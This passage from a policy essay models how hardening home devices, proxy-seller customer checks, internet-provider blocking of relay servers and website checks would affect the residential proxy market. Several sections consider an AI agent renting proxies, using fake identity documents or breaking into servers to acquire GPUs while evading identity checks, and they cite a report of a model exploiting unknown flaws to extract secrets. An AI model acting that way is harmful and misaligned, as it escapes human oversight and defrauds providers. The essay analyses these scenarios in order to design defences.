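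Buterin's wording also fits residential proxies badly, because an AI agent that rents a proxy isn't the one that took over the television box. The manufacturer or a botnet operator did that long before. A court might therefore decide that the rule doesn't apply, even though the agent used the box's connection.

Liability would be fairer for people who knowingly rent out their connections, since they can stop at any time. It would also be fairer for the manufacturer or importer of an infected box, which can choose its suppliers and test the firmware. A household could reasonably have a smaller duty, such as unplugging a box once someone shows that it is infected.

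### A simple model of supply and price

Suppose all home connections are interchangeable and sellers compete in a single market. Google found that proxy companies buy capacity from competitors when they lose their own devices, which gives some support to this assumption.

Two numbers describe how people respond to the price. The supply elasticity, s, is the percentage by which the amount on offer rises when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity, d, is the percentage by which the amount customers want falls. If both numbers stay constant, then at a price P:

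- sellers offer A × P^s
- customers want B × P^(−d)

A and B are constants that depend on the size of the market. The two amounts are equal at the original price, P₀, so A × P₀^s = B × P₀^(−d), which rearranges to P₀^(s+d) = B/A.

Hardening leaves only a fraction R of the supply at any given price, so sellers now offer R × A × P^s. Supply and demand are equal again at a new price, P₁, for which P₁^(s+d) = B/(R × A). That is the original value of P₀^(s+d) divided by R. Taking the root of both sides gives:

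P₁/P₀ = R^(−1/(s+d))

When s + d = 1, the new price is the old one divided by R, so halving the supply doubles the price. The price rises less when the elasticities are larger, because sellers find more replacements or more customers leave.

R depends on how home devices joined the network. In an illustrative mix, 40% of the supply comes from code installed at the factory, 30% from SDKs in apps, 10% from break-ins and 20% from volunteers. Narrow hardening that stopped 60% of break-ins would remove 6% of the supply, leaving R = 0.94. Broad hardening that stopped 60% of the supply from factory code, SDKs and break-ins would remove 48%, leaving R = 0.52.

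| s + d | Price rise with narrow hardening | Price rise with broad hardening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 270% |
| 1 | 6% | 92% |
| 2 | 3% | 39% |
| 3 | 2% | 24% |

Broad hardening has a much larger effect in every row because it reaches 80% of the supply instead of 10%. But even a perfect rule for new boxes would take about four years to remove 60% of the old infected ones if households replaced a fifth of those remaining each year. An app-store ban could work faster if the store also removed the apps from devices that already had them.

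### The effect on total costs

When the price of the address rises, a customer's total costs rise by a smaller percentage because the other costs stay the same. If the address made up a fraction a of the original total and its price is multiplied by m, the other costs remain 1 − a and the address now costs a × m. The new total is therefore 1 + a(m − 1) times the old one.

The table applies this to a bulk user who spends half their money on addresses and to three of the earlier examples, all with s + d = 1.

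| Customer | Address's share of original cost | Rise with narrow hardening | Rise with broad hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk user | 50% | 3% | 46% |
| Someone opening the simplest kind of account | 43% | 3% | 40% |
| Someone renting eight GPUs for a month | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Someone opening an account that requires a card and identity document | 0.07% | Less than 0.01% | 0.06% |

Broad hardening would raise the GPU renter's cost for ten gigabytes of proxy traffic from $40 to $77. The extra $37 would add 0.2% to the renter's total cost at the median GPU price and about 0.3% at the cheaper one-year contract rate.

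More complete hardening would still add little to the GPU renter's total cost. If it eliminated every factory backdoor, SDK and break-in, only the 20% of supply that comes from volunteers would remain. The proxy price would be five times as high, but the renter's total would rise by 0.8%. To raise that total by 10%, hardening would have to remove 98% of the supply, including most of the volunteers.

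A 46% rise would matter much more to a password guesser, who might reuse addresses more often or try fewer passwords to save money.

### Where the model could be wrong

The assumed shares could easily be wrong. Kimwolf alone broke into more than 1.8 million devices, so 10% may be too low for break-ins. If break-ins supplied 40%, narrow hardening that stopped 60% of them would leave R = 0.76 and raise the price by 32%. However, many of Kimwolf's boxes may already have had proxy SDKs, which closing the debugging port would not have removed, so those boxes would still have been exit nodes.

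A household can also have more than one source of proxy traffic. If two unrelated programs relay traffic through a connection and hardening has a 60% chance of removing each one, it has only a 36% chance of removing both. If every connection in the three groups were like this, broad hardening would leave R = 0.71 and raise the price by 40% instead of 92%. Replacing a box would remove every proxy program on it, but not one on a phone in the same home.

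The elasticities are just as uncertain, and they probably change over time. Sellers can't enrol a million new devices quickly, so s + d could be as low as 0.5 at first, in which case broad hardening would raise the price to 3.7 times its old level. Over the next year or two, sellers could pay developers more to include their SDKs or find another manufacturer like Videostrong. If s + d rose to 2, the price would settle 39% above its old level.

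Sellers can also send more traffic through each remaining device, because most home connections are idle for much of the day. Lost bandwidth is therefore easier to replace than lost addresses. A scraper who needs a lot of data might notice little change, while a fraudster who needs thousands of different addresses would have fewer to choose from.

The takedowns don't help much in estimating these numbers. Layer3 Intel's estimate for NetNut was about 1.5% of the supply, and losing that much should raise the price by about 1.5% if s + d = 1. Some sellers' list prices rose or fell by more than 40% in a year, so nobody would notice a 1.5% rise.

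Hardening home equipment wouldn't affect ISP proxies, so their price roughly limits what some customers would pay for residential traffic. Bright Data sells ISP proxies from $1.30 each, while enough residential traffic to open one account costs 20 cents. If residential traffic rose to more than six and a half times its current price, someone who wanted a single account would pay less for an ISP address, assuming the site accepted it. But there are far fewer ISP addresses, so a rush of new customers would raise their price too.

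Home IP addresses are not really interchangeable. European rules will mostly affect devices sold in Europe, so customers who need a German address could face a steep price rise, while those who can use any country pay little more. Hardening might also remove the best addresses first, because households that update their routers and buy well-known brands of television may have the addresses with the cleanest records. The remaining devices would carry more traffic, so websites would flag more of their addresses.

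A shortage of clean addresses could have a sudden effect that the formula doesn't capture. Suppose a bank accepts only unflagged addresses in the applicant's own city, and a seller has 100 of them for 60 customers. Losing 20 would leave enough for everyone. With broad hardening, only 52 would remain, and eight customers would have to go without, outbid the others, or use an address the bank might reject.

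A shortage like this is less likely across the whole market. Layer3 Intel counts more than 70 million live addresses, and broad hardening would still leave over 36 million of them.

AI could lower the price by making it easier to break into devices. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post from July 2026, cites an OpenAI announcement that one of its models had exploited several previously unknown flaws to obtain secret information from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Home routers are often less well defended. If AI tripled the supply from break-ins, the total supply would grow by 20% and the price would fall by 17% when s + d = 1. Narrow hardening that stopped 60% of those break-ins would limit the fall to 2%. The price would be 18% higher than without hardening, compared with 6% higher in the original example. Narrow hardening therefore becomes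 more valuable as attackers get better at finding flaws.

The same models can help manufacturers find flaws and write fixes. But a fix is useful only if the manufacturer releases it and the device can install it, while an attacker can exploit the flaw without anyone's cooperation. Many home devices no longer receive updates, and some never did. For these devices, AI is likely to help attackers more than defenders until households replace them. The longer support periods in the Cyber Resilience Act could reduce the attackers' advantage for newer products, but they won't remove factory-installed code that the manufacturer wants to keep.

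## Would it work better to act on proxy sellers, internet providers or the sites visited?

Banks, cloud companies and other sites are best placed to stop a well-funded proxy customer because they can require more than a home IP address. Internet providers could block the servers that exit nodes connect to, which would probably cut off the nodes faster than improving device security. Rules for proxy sellers would mostly affect the careful ones unless governments could also reach the resellers and botnets that serve everyone else.

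### Customer checks at proxy sellers

A seller that checks its customers asks for an identity document or company registration, and may also ask what they plan to do. It can then refuse some buyers and tell investigators who the others are. Bright Data vets companies before selling them residential access, and Honeygain's background check kept out a team of researchers. Some sellers also publish their policies. For example, Oxylabs links to a handbook on where its addresses come from.

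A check at sign-up does little if the seller ignores what customers do afterwards. NetNut said it checked its customers. Qurium enrolled a device in Popa, NetNut's botnet, and recorded more than ten million requests. Qurium's *The Uncomfortable Truth Behind Ethical Web Scraping* reports that the traffic went far beyond ordinary browsing or collecting public data. Popa also served IPIDEA, so some of the traffic may not have come from NetNut's customers.

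Some sellers openly court customers who want to break other companies' rules. *A First Look at User-Installed Residential Proxies From a Network Operator's Perspective*, by Khan, Chiapponi and colleagues, quotes IPRoyal's website recommending a residential proxy as the best way around social networks' limits on the number of accounts. The researchers ran eight bandwidth-sharing apps for a total of seven and a half months. Traffic through IPRoyal's app included many connections to the dating apps Tinder and happn, which the researchers think probably involved fraud. Verifying such customers' names would create useful records but might not prevent much abuse.

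About 99% of the recorded traffic was encrypted, but proxy sellers still know where it is going. A law could require sellers to block mail servers and bank login pages by default and unblock them only for customers with a good reason.

Sellers could also do more to protect the homes they use. Sundvall and Brunsdon say an ethically designed proxy would block access to other devices in the home. After Kimwolf, dozens of providers blocked this access, but at least one did not. *How Peer2Profit and Astroproxy Turn Your Bandwidth Into Someone Else's Product* reports that researchers at the security company Silent Push could still reach a home router's settings page through a service called Astroproxy. They told the provider before publishing, but it did not fix the problem.

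### Proof of consent

No regulator defines "ethically sourced", so sellers can decide what it means. According to Khan and colleagues, sellers usually say that householders know third parties will use their connection, agree to this and receive something in return. Hola, a free VPN, shows how weak these conditions can be. Its licence agreement says that free users may become exit nodes for Bright Data, and they can opt out only by paying for a subscription.

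A stricter rule could require a record for every device, showing what the owner saw, when they agreed and through which app. Auditors could then contact a random sample of owners. The agreement would have to come from the device's owner, because someone else may be collecting the payment. Criminals used a botnet called PrivateLoader to install Peer2Profit, a bandwidth-sharing program, on large numbers of hacked computers. Whoever received the payments had presumably agreed to the terms. An auditor might notice that one payment account had a thousand devices, each in a different home.

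Sellers could probably afford such checks. An address that Silent Push enrolled in Peer2Profit was on sale through Astroproxy about ten minutes later. Peer2Profit paid householders $0.28 a gigabyte for their traffic, and Astroproxy sold it for $7.60, 27 times as much. Khan and colleagues earned $53.54 for relaying 178 GB through seven apps, or about $0.30 a gigabyte.

These margins also suggest that sellers could replace some hijacked devices by paying volunteers more. Even if volunteers received ten times as much, Astroproxy could keep its price the same and have $4.80 a gigabyte left for other costs and profit. A ban on hijacked devices might therefore raise prices by less than the fivefold increase in the earlier model, if enough people volunteered at the higher rate.

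### Duties on resellers and policy proposals

One careful proxy seller can't do much about a home connection that other companies also sell. Muncaster reports that the campaign group Digital Citizens Alliance and the investigation firm risk3sixty tracked 26 million residential IP addresses over 30 days and found nearly half of them at more than one proxy seller. A customer who fails one company's check may be able to rent the same connection from another.

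A reseller rule could make the company that runs the gateway responsible for knowing who the final customer is, even if another brand took the payment. The rule would also have to cover VPN companies. Khan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that some commercial VPNs route subscribers through residential proxies to get around regional blocks, so one customer of the proxy company may represent thousands of people.

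Policy work on this is at an early stage. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, held a roundtable with internet providers, security researchers and law enforcement in early 2026. IST's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026) says many people in Washington had never heard of residential proxies. It identifies app stores and retailers as the main points of leverage over supply. IST asks what help these stores and retailers need to recognise proxy SDKs, how sellers deal with the companies that recruit home devices, and whether existing legal powers are enough to disrupt the networks.

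These are mostly questions for further work, and IST did not propose a licensing system or a specific customer check. It is hard to find a bill introduced in Congress in 2026 that would impose either. App stores have moved faster. Whittaker reports that Samsung has joined LG in banning proxy apps from its televisions.

If governments required customer checks, some sellers would move to countries without them, and botnet operators would ignore the requirement. Those operators already undercut legitimate sellers on price, and not checking identities would give them another advantage. Checks would still hinder small-time fraudsters who use well-known brands for convenience, but a customer with more at stake could pass them with a shell company or a stolen identity.

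### How internet providers could find exit nodes

An exit node has to stay in contact with the proxy company's relay servers, which pass customers' traffic to and from home devices. The household's internet provider carries that connection, so it can look for subscribers whose devices contact known relay servers.

The relay servers are much easier to track than the homes. Silent Push found 60,247 addresses in Astroproxy's residential pool over 72 hours, with more than a thousand new ones appearing every hour. Peer2Profit, which supplied some of those homes, ran its relay servers on just four hosting companies' networks, and the servers changed little over time.

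*Exit Signs*, published in December 2026 by van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, tested this approach on a large national research and education network. The researchers collected 3,900 relay addresses used by 17 proxy providers over eight months, and found exit nodes at about 80% of the connected institutions. Ten of the providers used different servers for different regions, so a search from one country could miss some of the servers. The researchers kept a separate, up-to-date list for each provider, which matters because a hosting company may give an abandoned relay's address to an unrelated customer.

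A university can have tens of thousands of devices on its network, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how common exit nodes are in homes. Activity followed the working week and the academic term, which suggests that most exit nodes on campuses were personal devices. Many of these devices probably keep relaying traffic from their owners' homes during the holidays.

The researchers sent 72 notifications and received 47 replies, which showed that some users had not known about the software. The researchers say this casts doubt on providers' claims of ethical sourcing. The study covered software that users install, so finding factory backdoors or router malware would require other lists.

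Internet providers may also be able to detect relays they have never seen before. *Beyond RTT* (Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues, 2026) looked for patterns linking the traffic between a gateway and an exit node to the traffic the node relays. It tested this on 15 months of data on more than 110,000 proxy connections from EarnApp, Bright Data's bandwidth-sharing app. The system has a light version for large amounts of traffic and a slower one, based on deep learning, for cases where the operator is trying to hide. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* had already shown that machine learning could recognise relayed traffic. Both approaches require a view of the home's connection, which internet providers have but websites lack.

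### What providers could do about them

Once an internet provider finds an exit node, it can warn the customer, disconnect them or block the relay servers for all its customers. Warnings leave the choice to customers, but work only if they act. Even among institutions with computer staff, about a third did not reply to warnings, and a household might mistake one for a scam. Disconnection gets customers' attention, but it punishes a family for a device that may have been infected when they bought it.

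Blocking the relay servers requires no action from the household and works however the device joined the network. If providers serving 60% of exit nodes blocked these servers, and 80% of the affected nodes stayed offline, the market would lose 48% of its supply, as in the earlier example of broad hardening. The simple model would again predict a 92% price rise when the two elasticities add up to one. Blocking could achieve this in weeks rather than the years it would take to replace infected boxes.

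The loss might not last, because proxy operators can move servers in weeks too, as G3Proxy's did after the IPIDEA takedown. They could also put relays at large cloud companies, where a careless block would cut off unrelated websites. Each move takes time and money, but somebody has to keep updating the lists, and a proxy seller has more reason to pay for moving than an internet provider has to pay for updates. IST says providers already share information and work with law enforcement, but can't solve the problem alone.

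Consent also complicates blocking by internet providers. A provider may be entitled to block paid bandwidth sharing if its contract forbids customers to resell their connection. But if the provider allows resale, and the householder and the proxy company have both followed the law, blocking the relay is harder to justify. A list of the networks that use hijacked devices would help, although many networks mix hijacked devices with those whose owners agreed to take part.

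This method does not work on ISP proxies, because they have no home device that contacts a relay. In the Spur article *Monetizing the Last Mile*, Sean S. (2026) counts NetNut among the largest operators in this business. Internet providers could deal with this part of the market more simply, by refusing to rent addresses to proxy sellers.

### What a website can tell from the address

A website can look up each visitor's address in a list of known residential proxies. In tests by the Digital Citizens Alliance and risk3sixty, 85% of the addresses from seven providers were already flagged for probable fraud. Proxyway checked a different database and got much lower figures, between 17% and 56% for the sellers described earlier, so a site's results will depend heavily on which list it buys.

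IPinfo, which sells data on proxy addresses, says a useful list must distinguish addresses currently in a proxy pool from those that have returned to ordinary use. A site that keeps addresses on its list too long will block households that have just been assigned them, but if it removes them too soon, it will miss exit nodes that were only switched off for the night.

Even a perfectly current list can't separate the proxy customer from the household, because both use the same address at the same time. Sharing through carrier-grade NAT makes this much worse. Cloudflare gives the example of an apartment building whose residents all reach a site through one address, so that their combined visits look like a bot's. If a proportion p of households have an exit node, the chance that an address shared by n households has at least one is:

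1 − (1 − p)^n

If 500 households share an IP address and one household in a thousand has an exit node, there is a 39% chance that the address has at least one exit node behind it. The chance rises to over 99% if one household in a hundred has one. At that higher rate, a site that blocked every such address would shut out nearly all the customers of a provider that shares addresses this heavily, though almost none of them had done anything wrong.

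### Timing tests

A site can run a timing test on each connection, so in principle it can admit a family and block a stranger using the family's address. Barnes and Tamayo found a large timing gap between proxied and direct connections to servers in five regions. But in a separate test across the United States, 12.4% of direct connections exceeded the 50-millisecond threshold and would have been wrongly marked as proxied.

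That error rate would be a serious problem for a busy site. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 visits come through proxies and the test catches all of them. It would also flag 12.4% of the 99,000 direct visits, or 12,276. More than nine in ten flagged visits would therefore be direct. Chiapponi and colleagues, who proposed the threshold, reported very low error rates, so the rate evidently varies between settings. Satellite connections and some company networks can also delay traffic in ways that resemble a proxy.

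Ali and colleagues consider tests based on timing alone fundamentally flawed, because proxy operators can disguise the gap. A site could still respond to a suspicious result with a further check, such as asking the customer to confirm their phone number, which would annoy a genuine customer far less than being refused.

### Checks that don't depend on the address

AI agents are making a visitor's address less informative even when nobody is trying to hide. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), researchers sent web agents to sites built to observe them. ChatGPT Agent always arrived from Cloudflare's data-centre addresses. Browser Use and Skyvern, which also run agents in the cloud, advertise American residential proxies, and the researchers saw connections consistent with them. Agents running on a person's own computer used that person's home address. A site that trusted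 home addresses would therefore admit some agents and block others for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. The researchers then studied other signals, such as technical details of the visitor's connection and browser.

Sites can also require a second factor at login, such as a code from the owner's phone, which defeats most password guessing from any address. The test account through which Russian hackers entered Microsoft had no second factor. With one, their residential proxies would probably not have been enough to get them in. A second factor only protects existing accounts, though, and doesn't help a company decide whether to trust a new customer.

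### Do cloud companies have to check their customers?

The United States does not generally require cloud companies to verify who rents their servers. A January 2021 executive order required the Commerce Department to write a rule for foreign customers, and the department proposed one in January 2024. It would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to collect details such as names, payment information and IP addresses, and to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have had to report some foreign customers who trained large AI models. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the reporting requirement, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule on identity checks.

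The proposal would also have created a new reason to use proxies, because its identity checks applied only to foreigners. An agent with an American home IP address, phone number and payment card might have passed as a domestic customer. Checking all customers would remove that reason, but many more people would have to hand over documents.

India's rule covers domestic customers as well as foreign ones. In 2022 its computer emergency agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud companies and VPN providers to keep customers' validated names, addresses and phone numbers, along with the IP address used to sign up, for at least five years. Several large VPN companies responded by removing their servers from India and offering Indian IP addresses from machines abroad. China has broad real-name rules for online services, and its large cloud companies verify customers. The European Union doesn't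 seem to have a general identity rule for people who rent servers.

### An agent with money but no identity

An identity check could stop an agent that is rich enough to ignore the price of a proxy, but only if the check is hard to fool. In the earlier example, a fake card and identity document cost $300, about 1.5% of the monthly bill for eight GPUs, assuming they worked the first time. If a proportion q of applications succeed and every failure wastes the card and document, each successful account costs $300/q on average.

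| Applications that succeed | Average cost of one account | Share of the $19,526 monthly GPU bill |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $300 | 1.5% |
| 50% | $600 | 3% |
| 10% | $3,000 | 15% |
| 1% | $30,000 | 154% |

The success rates in the table are invented, but they show how much depends on the quality of the check. A company that rejects 99% of false identities raises costs for the people using them far more than any likely rise in proxy prices would. It also gains time, because each failed attempt may help it recognise the next. The current GPU shortage helps, because a company whose servers are fully booked loses little by turning away a doubtful applicant.

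An agent would look for the weakest check, and a single lenient provider may be enough. If it paid someone to pass the check, that person could at least be questioned or prosecuted. Identity checks would not stop an agent that broke into servers instead of renting them.

### Costs to privacy, research and people avoiding censorship

Whittaker quotes a security chief who believes that no legitimate use of residential proxies justifies the harm they cause. That is easier to accept for price monitoring than for research. Khan and colleagues note that researchers have used the proxies to discover networks that tamper with web traffic and to study the system that protects internet names from forgery. Much of what is publicly known about the proxy industry also comes from people who bought access to it. A strict seller could turn such researchers away, as Honeygain did, and so avoid scrutiny.

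Bot checks by websites also affect research. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) finds that most popular sites run on infrastructure that can detect bots, but that studies based on automated visits routinely fail to report its effects. If sites blocked more of these visits, some studies would describe a less representative part of the web, and their readers wouldn't know.

People in countries that censor the internet have more to lose from these measures. A home IP address abroad is harder for a censor to block than a VPN company's server, and passport checks would put dissidents' names in a database that a government might demand or a thief might steal. Tools for detecting exit nodes could also help censors, who look for similar signs of relayed traffic. Snowflake, a Tor project, lets volunteers relay traffic for censored users through their own browsers. An internet provider that blocked all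 relaying would stop these volunteers along with the botnets. Blocking only particular companies' relay servers, or asking for identity documents only from people who want to rent powerful hardware, would do much less damage.

### Measures that work when price hardly matters

Reducing the supply of home connections is unlikely to stop a well-funded customer, who needs only a few. Customer checks at proxy sellers would also leave such a customer with other options. If sellers had refused the Chinese hacking group QTFY, for example, it could presumably have relied more on hijacked devices.

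A partial shortage of home connections may push some proxy traffic onto addresses that websites can recognise more easily. Help Net Security's *Residential proxies make a mockery of IP-based defenses* reports that residential sessions linked to IPIDEA fell by 46% between December 2025 and February 2026, and that some activity appears to have shifted to hosting companies' addresses. However, a customer willing to pay for one of the remaining home connections could still get one.

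The more promising approach is for sites to give less weight to a home internet connection. If a bank or cloud company doesn't trust applicants more for connecting from a home, renting access to many home connections won't help them. The company would then have to rely on identity, payment history and what customers do after signing up, and more of its genuine customers would have to prove who they are. A cloud company could limit that burden by letting new customers rent a small server with few questions and checking them thoroughly before they rent eight GPUs.
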